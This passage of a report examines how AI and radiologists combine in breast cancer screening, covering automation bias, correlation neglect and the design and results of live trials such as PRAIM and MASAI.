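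Fifteen of the cancers were missed by at least one of the five human first readers, and 8 were missed by the AI. This comparison favours the AI, because a cancer counts as a human miss if any one of the five readers missed it. The counts are also hard to reconcile with the reported sensitivities. The AI and the average radiologist both had a sensitivity of about 84%, which would mean about 15 misses each.

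The table below counts each breast separately for each second reader and combines AI and human first reads.

| What the first reader did | Number of readings | What the second reader changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Found it in 20 |
| Flagged a cancer | 316 | Dismissed it in 13 |
| Flagged a healthy breast | 394 | Cleared it in 193 |
| Cleared a healthy breast | 998 | Flagged it in 55 |

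The second readers repeated the first reader's miss 32 times. The published sensitivities imply that about 16 of these followed an AI read and about 16 a human one, so there is no sign that readers copied the AI's misses more than a colleague's.

After accounting for whether the first read was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that read came from the AI. This was mainly because the second readers cleared more of the AI's false alarms. They corrected 63% of the false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. They also corrected more errors when they knew who the first reader was (19.1% of cases) than when they didn't (13.6%).

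But the AI had correctly marked all 13 of the cancers they dismissed. Final sensitivity was 85% when the AI read first and 91% when a radiologist did. Without the 13 dismissals, sensitivity with the AI reading first would have been about 92%.

The readers had good reason to doubt this AI. Its specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the average radiologist, and the readers had received a summary of its typical errors. People may find it easier to stay critical of an AI that often raises false alarms than of one that is nearly always right.

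### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a reader who weighs the AI's answer carefully can become too confident when it matches their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. Two flags mean an 83% chance if they rest on separate evidence, but if both are based on the same shadow on an X-ray, the chance stays close to 6.5%. Treating such flags as independent is called correlation neglect.

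Amin and colleagues model a human and an AI that each estimate an unknown quantity from many small pieces of evidence. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. The human knows how accurate the AI is but treats all of the AI's evidence as new, and so counts the shared pieces twice.

The strength of the evidence is measured by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate based on it. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τₕ that of the human's evidence and τₐ that of the AI's. The average squared errors are:

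- human alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τₕ)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τₐ)
- human who sees the AI's answer and neglects the overlap: 1 / *T* + 2λτₐ / *T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τₕ + τₐ

In the last formula, the first term is the error if all the evidence were independent, and the second is the error the overlap adds. The next table applies the model to a human with 100 pieces of evidence and prior knowledge worth another 100, assuming a 70% overlap. Lower numbers are better.

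| AI's evidence | Human alone | Human who allows for the overlap | Human who neglects it | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 pieces, 35 of them shared | 0.500 | 0.486 | 0.512 | 0.667 |
| 100 pieces, 70 shared | 0.500 | 0.459 | 0.489 | 0.500 |
| 120 pieces, 84 shared | 0.500 | 0.442 | 0.477 | 0.455 |

In the first row, the AI has 15 pieces of evidence that the human lacks, yet seeing its answer makes the human's estimates worse. In the second row, the human with AI is more accurate than either alone. In the third, the AI still helps the human, but the AI alone would be more accurate than the human with AI.

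The general conditions depend on the overlap:

- If λ is below one half, seeing the AI's answer always helps the human.
- If λ is above one half, it makes the human worse whenever τₐ is less than (τ₀ + τₕ)(2λ − 1), which is 80 pieces of evidence in this example.
- If λ is above ½ + τₕ / (2(τ₀ + τₕ)), which is 0.75 here, the human with AI can never beat both the human alone and the AI alone.

A human who correctly allowed for the overlap between their own errors and the AI's would never do worse by seeing the AI's answer. Training the AI on what people tend to miss is one way to reduce this overlap, which makes allowing for it less important.

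λ may be high for mammography because the AI and the radiologist look at the same image, but Amin and colleagues leave measuring it to future work. Real readers may also differ from the human in the model. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) discusses an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists neglected the overlap but also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and on average gained nothing from them. Giving the AI less weight reduces the double counting but also underuses the new evidence it provides. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) extends this kind of model to classification tasks and treats trust in the AI as a separate factor.

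### When to show the AI's answer

A service can show the AI's answer from the start, show it after the reader has recorded a decision, or hide it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the first two options. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

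| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a first answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering before seeing the AI's advice seems to have made radiologists less likely to copy it, but it also reduced the benefit of correct advice. Radiologists who had already answered changed their minds on only 5% of the findings where the AI disagreed with them. Neither group matched the AI's own accuracy of 94%. Recording a first answer didn't slow the radiologists down, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. With 19 participants, the small differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

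The reluctance to revise is a problem for the safety net because the warning arrives after the radiologist has called the exam normal. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes other designs that delay the AI's answer, showing it only on request or after a 30-second wait.

The third option, hiding the answer, works only if there is another way to settle disagreements. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, simulated a scheme in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. On ten datasets, ranging from skin cancer to fake videos, the scheme was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice.

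The difference comes from how the two methods settle disagreements:

| | Share of all cases | Right answer when one person sees the AI's advice | Right answer when a second person breaks the tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw advice that contradicted their own answer usually kept their answer, whether or not it was right. The tie-breakers, who didn't see the AI's answer, matched it twice as often as those people did when it was correct. But when the AI was wrong, they made the same error 53% of the time. Hiding the AI's answer prevents people from copying it, but can't remove errors that arise because a case is hard for both.

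The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the method needs a second person to break ties in 20% to 49% of cases, and a second opinion might also have helped the people who saw the AI's advice. The method did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations on a task where people were barely better than chance.

The case for hiding the AI's answer is stronger in a referral scheme than in ordinary reading, because people mainly see exams on which the AI's result is uncertain. Of the 35 referred cancers in the example, the AI could help the human find only 2, while the human could miss 5 by copying it. The reader can still see the AI's answer after recording a decision. This also gives the service a record of independent human decisions, which it needs to keep its joint error table up to date. The separation still isn't complete, because a reader who knows how the scheme works can infer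 from the referral that the AI's result was uncertain.

### Cancers that readers find with the AI's help

The main argument for showing readers the AI's answer is that it also helps them catch cancers. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This makes the search more efficient when the AI's marks are right, but it could explain why readers overlook a cancer the AI hasn't marked. According to RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, the researchers are now studying whether to show the AI's information immediately or on request. They are also developing ways to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that readers see its advice only when it is likely to help.

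The Swedish MASAI trial used a version of the commit-first approach. Its readers looked at each exam before seeing the AI's marks, as Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The AI group had 244 screen-detected cancers, compared with 203 under standard double reading. The increase can't be attributed entirely to the marks, because the AI also selected the riskiest exams for a second human reader.

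In the Aberdeen study by de Vries and colleagues, senior readers reviewed the exams of 1,345 women flagged by the AI. They recalled only 55 of the women and found 11 additional cancers. That is one cancer for every five recalls, about the same as in the centre's routine screening. The readers dismissed more than half of the flagged exams after looking at earlier mammograms. Experienced readers can therefore use late AI warnings without recalling everyone, especially when they have evidence that the AI lacks. The study doesn't show how many cancers the readers dismissed.

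Reliance on the AI may also change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. Their disagreements with it fell sharply in the first two years and then levelled off. They may have learned when the AI was right or begun to defer to it. A service can't tell which from disagreement rates alone, so it would need to check the errors as well.

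### Reading a queue with more cancers

Human accuracy on the whole caseload may not carry over to a referred queue with more cancers, even if the readers never see the AI's answers. For the 758 exams in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the original screening had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. When the study's radiologists read the same exams without AI, in a list where half of the women had cancer, sensitivity was 81% and specificity 67%. They had not been told the proportion but probably noticed that it was high. The results may also have differed because these were different radiologists, they had no earlier images, and their decisions had no consequences for patients. A real referral queue would also contain far fewer cancers. In comments reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Dr. Wolfe of Harvard Medical School points out that removing half of the exams would raise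 the cancer rate only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. He adds that people miss more when the thing they are looking for is rarer. Past readings therefore probably understate sensitivity and overstate specificity in a queue with more cancers, though perhaps only slightly when the rate doubles. The effect should be smaller still in the Dutch scheme, where the cancer rate hardly changes.

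## Testing the combination in live screening

Simulations on old mammograms can't show whether further tests would have found a tumour in the women whom only the AI flagged, or how radiologists would react to the AI. A live test can show both if it records enough data.

### What a live test has to record

A test of complementarity needs four records:

- the AI's decision
- the human's decision, made without seeing the AI's
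- the combined decision, which determines whether the woman is recalled
- any cancer that doctors diagnose later, after a negative result

The first, second and fourth fill the joint error table, and the third shows how much of the possible gain the combination achieves.

Collecting all four for the same women is hard, because a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer can no longer give an unaided one. Many studies therefore compare two groups of women, one screened with AI and one without. This can show that the combination does better than humans alone, but not how the AI and the unaided humans would each have judged the same exam. The table shows what four live studies published.

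| | AI's decision | Human decision without AI | Combined decision | Later cancers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScreenTrustCAD (Stockholm) | All women | All women | All women | Follow-up planned |
| GEMINI (Aberdeen) | All women | All women | Partly live, partly simulated | Follow-up planned |
| PRAIM (Germany) | All women, as a tag or warning | Control group only | AI group only | Follow-up planned |
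| MASAI (Sweden) | AI group only | Control group only | AI group only | Two years |

### Separate readings in Stockholm and Aberdeen

The ScreenTrustCAD trial comes closest to a complete joint error table. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists and Lunit's AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without access to one another's answers. If any of them flagged an exam, it went to a consensus discussion, where two radiologists could see the AI's marks.

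This led to 269 cancer diagnoses. The AI and at least one radiologist had both flagged 227 of these cancers, the AI alone 19, and the radiologists alone 23. The number that all three missed is unknown. Because the trial recorded each reading separately, the researchers could work out what several arrangements would have found:

| First reading by | Exams sent to consensus | Women recalled | Cancers found |
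| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| AI and one radiologist | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| AI and two radiologists | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The AI with one radiologist found more cancers than two radiologists, with fewer recalls. It is less clear whether the pair is better than the AI alone. Adding a radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers but recalled 680 more healthy women, or about 45 for each extra cancer. That is worthwhile by the ratio of 162 that Fan's team used, but an AI with a lower threshold might have found those 15 cancers with fewer extra recalls. We can't tell from the trial, because a lower threshold would also flag women whom nobody tested.

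Even the "AI alone" arrangement depended on people, who held consensus discussions and dismissed 73% of the exams the AI had flagged. Without those discussions, 3,162 women would have been recalled instead of 861.

In these discussions, the radiologists recalled only 87 of the 1,898 women (4.6%) whose exams only the AI had flagged, compared with 40% of the women whom a radiologist had flagged. Among the women recalled, 22% of the AI-only group had cancer, compared with 15% of the other group. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two colleagues had cleared the exam made the radiologists more likely to dismiss the AI's flag. If so, the 19 cancers found in the AI-only group are probably an undercount of those that only the AI could detect.

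In the GEMINI study by de Vries and colleagues, the senior readers in Aberdeen were similarly sceptical and recalled 4.1% of the women whom only the AI had flagged. Their review added 11 cancers to the 106 that readers had found in routine double reading, without seeing the AI's results. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, so in those cases the AI prompted another look at an exam that a reader had already found suspicious.

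The Aberdeen team's main proposal keeps this extra review and also lets the AI replace the second reader when the AI and the first reader both find nothing suspicious. The combination would find 10.4% more cancers with almost the same number of recalls, and cut human reading by up to 31%. However, only the extra review was tested in live screening. The reduction in reading comes from a simulation, which assumes that first readers would be just as careful if they knew that no colleague would check the exam.

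The AI also did not assess many of the Aberdeen exams. It rejected about one in ten of those it received because they fell outside its intended use, and a software fault kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching it. A referral scheme needs enough human readers for such exams.

### Normal tags and warnings in Germany

PRAIM tested a version of the German referral scheme in routine practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists could read each exam either in their usual software or in a viewer made by Vara, which offered two kinds of AI help:

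- A "normal" tag marked the exams that the AI found highly unsuspicious, about 57% of the total. Radiologists saw the tag in their worklist before they opened the exam.
- A safety net covered the most suspicious 1.5%. Its warnings marked the suspicious region, and the radiologist could accept or reject them.

The AI gave no opinion on the rest. Two radiologists still read every exam and could overrule both the tag and the warning, whereas in a full referral scheme the AI would decide some exams alone.

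An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report in Vara's viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. For 59% of the AI group, only one reader used the viewer, so PRAIM mostly tested one reader with AI and one without.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

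### How exams came to be read with or without AI

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose the software for each exam and could see its tag first. Some read all the exams tagged normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for much of the study, and because consensus meetings ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same software. As a result, 59.4% of exams in the AI group were tagged normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group, so the control group had a higher proportion of suspicious exams.

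The researchers learned of this habit during data collection and changed their analysis plan. They calculated that a difference of five percentage points in how readily radiologists used the viewer could create a false difference of 13.6% in cancer detection.

They addressed this with overlap weighting. A model estimates the probability that an exam would be read with AI, based on the tag and on which radiologists read it. Each exam in the AI group is weighted by 1 minus that probability, and each exam in the control group by the probability itself. If a pair of radiologists used the AI for 90 of their 100 tagged exams, those 90 exams count 0.1 each and the other 10 count 0.9 each, so each group has a total weight of 9. Pairs who always or never used the AI contribute almost nothing.

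The table below uses the published counts to show what each part of the adjustment does. The middle row gives both groups the same share of tagged exams but does not account for who read them.

| | Cancers per 1,000 (AI / control) | Difference | Recalls per 1,000 (AI / control) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | 6.4 / 6.0 | +8% | 44.5 / 38.4 | +16% |
| Same share of tagged exams | 6.9 / 5.6 | +23% | 46.6 / 36.4 | +28% |
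| Tags and radiologists (the study's result) | 6.7 / 5.7 | +18% | 37.4 / 38.3 | −2.5% |

Every row shows more cancers found with AI, but the recall result changes direction depending solely on whether it is adjusted for who read the exams. The adjustment is reasonable, since radiologists differ widely in how many women they recall, and those who recalled more may also have used the viewer more. Still, the claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on how well the model adjusts for these differences.

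The researchers also tested the method on a placebo, an invented intervention that should have had no effect. The estimated difference in detection was reassuringly small at 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. That range includes a bias large enough to explain half of the reported gain.

The AI scored exams in both groups, and its scores suggest that a difference between the groups remains. Among exams without a normal tag, 3.7% in the AI group were suspicious enough for the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group. The way radiologists read the exams can't have affected these scores, so the untagged exams in the AI group were somewhat more suspicious to begin with. Weighting by radiologist may remove some of this difference.

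The control group's exams weren't read entirely without AI either. A radiologist who moved an exam to the usual software because it had no tag knew that the AI had not cleared it. This may have made radiologists more alert in the control group, in which case the study would understate the benefit of AI.

### Cancers that one caught and the other missed

PRAIM also counted individual corrections, which depend much less on the weighting. The safety net covered 3,959 exams in the AI group. Radiologists called 2,233 of them normal and saw the warning. They accepted it in 1,077 cases, 541 women were then recalled, and 204 had cancer. Those 204 cancers were 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group, and more than a third of the recalled women had cancer.

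According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, double reading without the warnings would have missed all 204 cancers. This may be too strong, because the warning appears when one radiologist calls an exam normal, and the second may have flagged some of these exams anyway.

Radiologists rejected 1,156 warnings, just over half of those they saw. Some of the women whose warnings were rejected may have had cancer, and only follow-up will show how many. The simulation that preceded PRAIM assumed that radiologists would accept every correct warning, so these women are the most useful group to follow up.

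Corrections in the other direction were much rarer. The next table shows what happened to exams with a normal tag.

| | AI group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exams tagged normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled despite the tag | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 tagged exams | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists who used the viewer found 20 cancers in exams that the AI had tagged as normal. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36. The tag may therefore have led them to overlook about 16 cancers, much as the missing prompts did in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference, and the radiologists in the two groups differed. The tag was expected to reduce false alarms on these exams, but it doesn't seem to have done so, since the recall rate was slightly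 higher with it.

The warnings added at most 204 cancers, and the tags may have led readers to miss about 16. That leaves a net gain of up to 0.7 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 13%. This is lower than the adjusted estimate of 17.6% but well within its confidence interval.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. Reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls would have been 15.0% lower than in the control group, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher. In the raw counts, leaving these exams unread would have missed the 20 cancers and spared 1,885 healthy women a recall, or 94 for each cancer missed. Fan's team would require 162, so the case for leaving these exams unread depends on the reading time saved. The number of cancers missed would also be larger compared with radiologists who had never seen the tag.

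PRAIM can't show how much time the tags themselves save. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged exams and 67 seconds on the others, which Sossavi and colleagues cite as a 43% fall in reading time. But these figures compare different exams within the AI group, and nobody measured reading times in the control group. Tagged exams are easier, so radiologists might have read them quickly without the tag.

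### What kind of cancers, and who paid for the study

Most of the extra cancers in PRAIM were in situ. Detection of these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. Some in situ cancers would later become invasive, so finding them early can prevent serious disease, but others would never cause harm. Follow-up should help show how many of the extra cancers were dangerous. If they were dangerous ones caught early, fewer interval cancers should appear in the AI group.

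Vara paid for the study and took part in its design, data collection, interpretation and writing. Three authors were Vara employees with stock options, and five were radiologists who took part in the study as Vara's customers. Two researchers at the University of Lübeck did the statistical analysis, and Vara employees reviewed it. The anonymised data and the analysis code are public, which is especially valuable because the recall result depends on the weighting.

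### A randomised trial in Sweden

MASAI avoided the problem of self-selection by assigning women to the two groups at random. Public bodies and a cancer charity paid for it. The AI, Transpara, scored each exam in the AI group from 1 to 10, and the score determined how radiologists read it:

- Scores from 1 to 7: one radiologist, without AI marks
- Scores of 8 and 9: one radiologist, with AI marks
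- Score of 10: two radiologists, with AI marks

Radiologists were also meant to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the AI's finding was obviously a false alarm. The results below combine the final trial report by Gommers and colleagues with counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI group | Double reading |
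| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and specificity did not fall. An earlier analysis had also found 44% fewer human reads in the AI group. Together, these results are strong evidence that the scheme is better than double reading.

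The evidence is weaker for the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand that an increase of less than 20% would count as non-inferior. The trial therefore rules out a large increase in interval cancers but doesn't establish a reduction.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared over the next two years. The two numbers would be much closer if the extra cancers were all ones that would otherwise have surfaced between screens. Chance may explain part of the gap. Many of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing ones that double reading would have found at the next screen or later, and some might never have caused harm.

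Each extra cancer found at screening raises the measured sensitivity, because it adds to both the cancers detected and the total, even if it would not have become an interval cancer. If the AI had prevented no interval cancers, leaving the AI group with the same 93 as the control group, its 338 cancers found at screening would still have given a sensitivity of 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement would remain. If the AI brought diagnoses forward, the next screening round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

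Unlike in PRAIM, the higher sensitivity did not come from in-situ cancers. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that sensitivity for these was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). These differences are encouraging, but the counts are too small to support ecancer's headline that AI leads to fewer aggressive and advanced cancers.

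MASAI doesn't show complementarity, because it had no group screened by AI alone. An AI with a well-chosen threshold might have done as well as the combination, or much worse. The trial also didn't test automatic clearing, since at least one radiologist read every exam.

It also can't fully separate the effects of sorting and marking. Removing the second reader from low-scoring exams is very unlikely to increase cancer detection by itself. The gain more likely came from the marks, the instruction to recall the highest-risk women, or closer attention to exams radiologists knew were high-risk. All three applied to the highest-scoring exams at once.

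Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that the team is now running the same AI on the control group's mammograms, which could supply most of the missing data. For each of those women, the researchers would have the AI's score, the decision of two radiologists who never saw it, and two years of follow-up. They could count how many of the 262 cancers that radiologists found would have been missed by the AI, and how many of the 93 interval cancers it would have flagged. This would give a full joint error table for a screening population, though some doubt would remain about women whom only the AI flagged, because nobody recalled them at the time.

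### Comparing the forms of integration

The review by Sossavi and colleagues compares three ways of adding AI to screening. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no change from reading without AI, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Studies | Cancers found | Women recalled | Change in first human reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI sorts the exams | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | −19% to −63% |
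| AI replaces one reader | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | −23% to −50% |
| AI marks the images | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | None |

The first row, on sorting, pools two kinds of scheme, and its figures describe neither well. In four of the five studies, all simulations, the AI cleared exams that nobody then read. Recalls fell by 8% to 22%, and detection changed by no more than about 5% either way. In the fifth, MASAI, the only live study in the row, a radiologist read every exam. In its interim results, recalls rose by 5% and detection by 20%. Sorting looks best because the pooled figures show fewer recalls and no loss of cancers, but the fall in recalls comes entirely from the simulations.

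The main drawback of using AI as a replacement reader is extra arbitration work. In simulations covered by the review, this work increased by as much as 305%. In the live trial in Stockholm, consensus discussions rose by 21%, from 4,104 to 4,972, which is far below most of the simulated increases. The review lists the trial's result as a 21% decrease, but this seems to be a sign error. The trial also had fewer recalls, because the consensus readers dismissed most of the additional flags.

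Only two of the 13 studies, MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, were prospective. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, another review from 2026, pooled these two with a Korean study of single reading. It found a detection ratio of 1.13 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55) but advises against using the figure because the three trials addressed different questions. A service choosing between workflows will learn more from the trial most like its own plan than from any average.

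### When the threshold shifts

Live tests have also shown that a threshold chosen on old mammograms may behave differently on new ones. In Stockholm, Dembrower and colleagues set the threshold so that the AI and one radiologist would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists, but in live use the AI and one radiologist found 4% more. In Aberdeen, the AI flagged 14.6% of exams, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same centre. The manufacturer had recommended recalibrating the AI first, but there was no time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI ran in the background on 9,266 live cases, its scores had shifted enough to require a new threshold.

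The software can change too. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM. This is realistic, but the results therefore describe several versions of the system rather than one. A live test should store the software version and the threshold with every AI decision. Otherwise, if the number of missed cancers rises, the service can't tell whether the AI, the mammography machines or the radiologists have changed.
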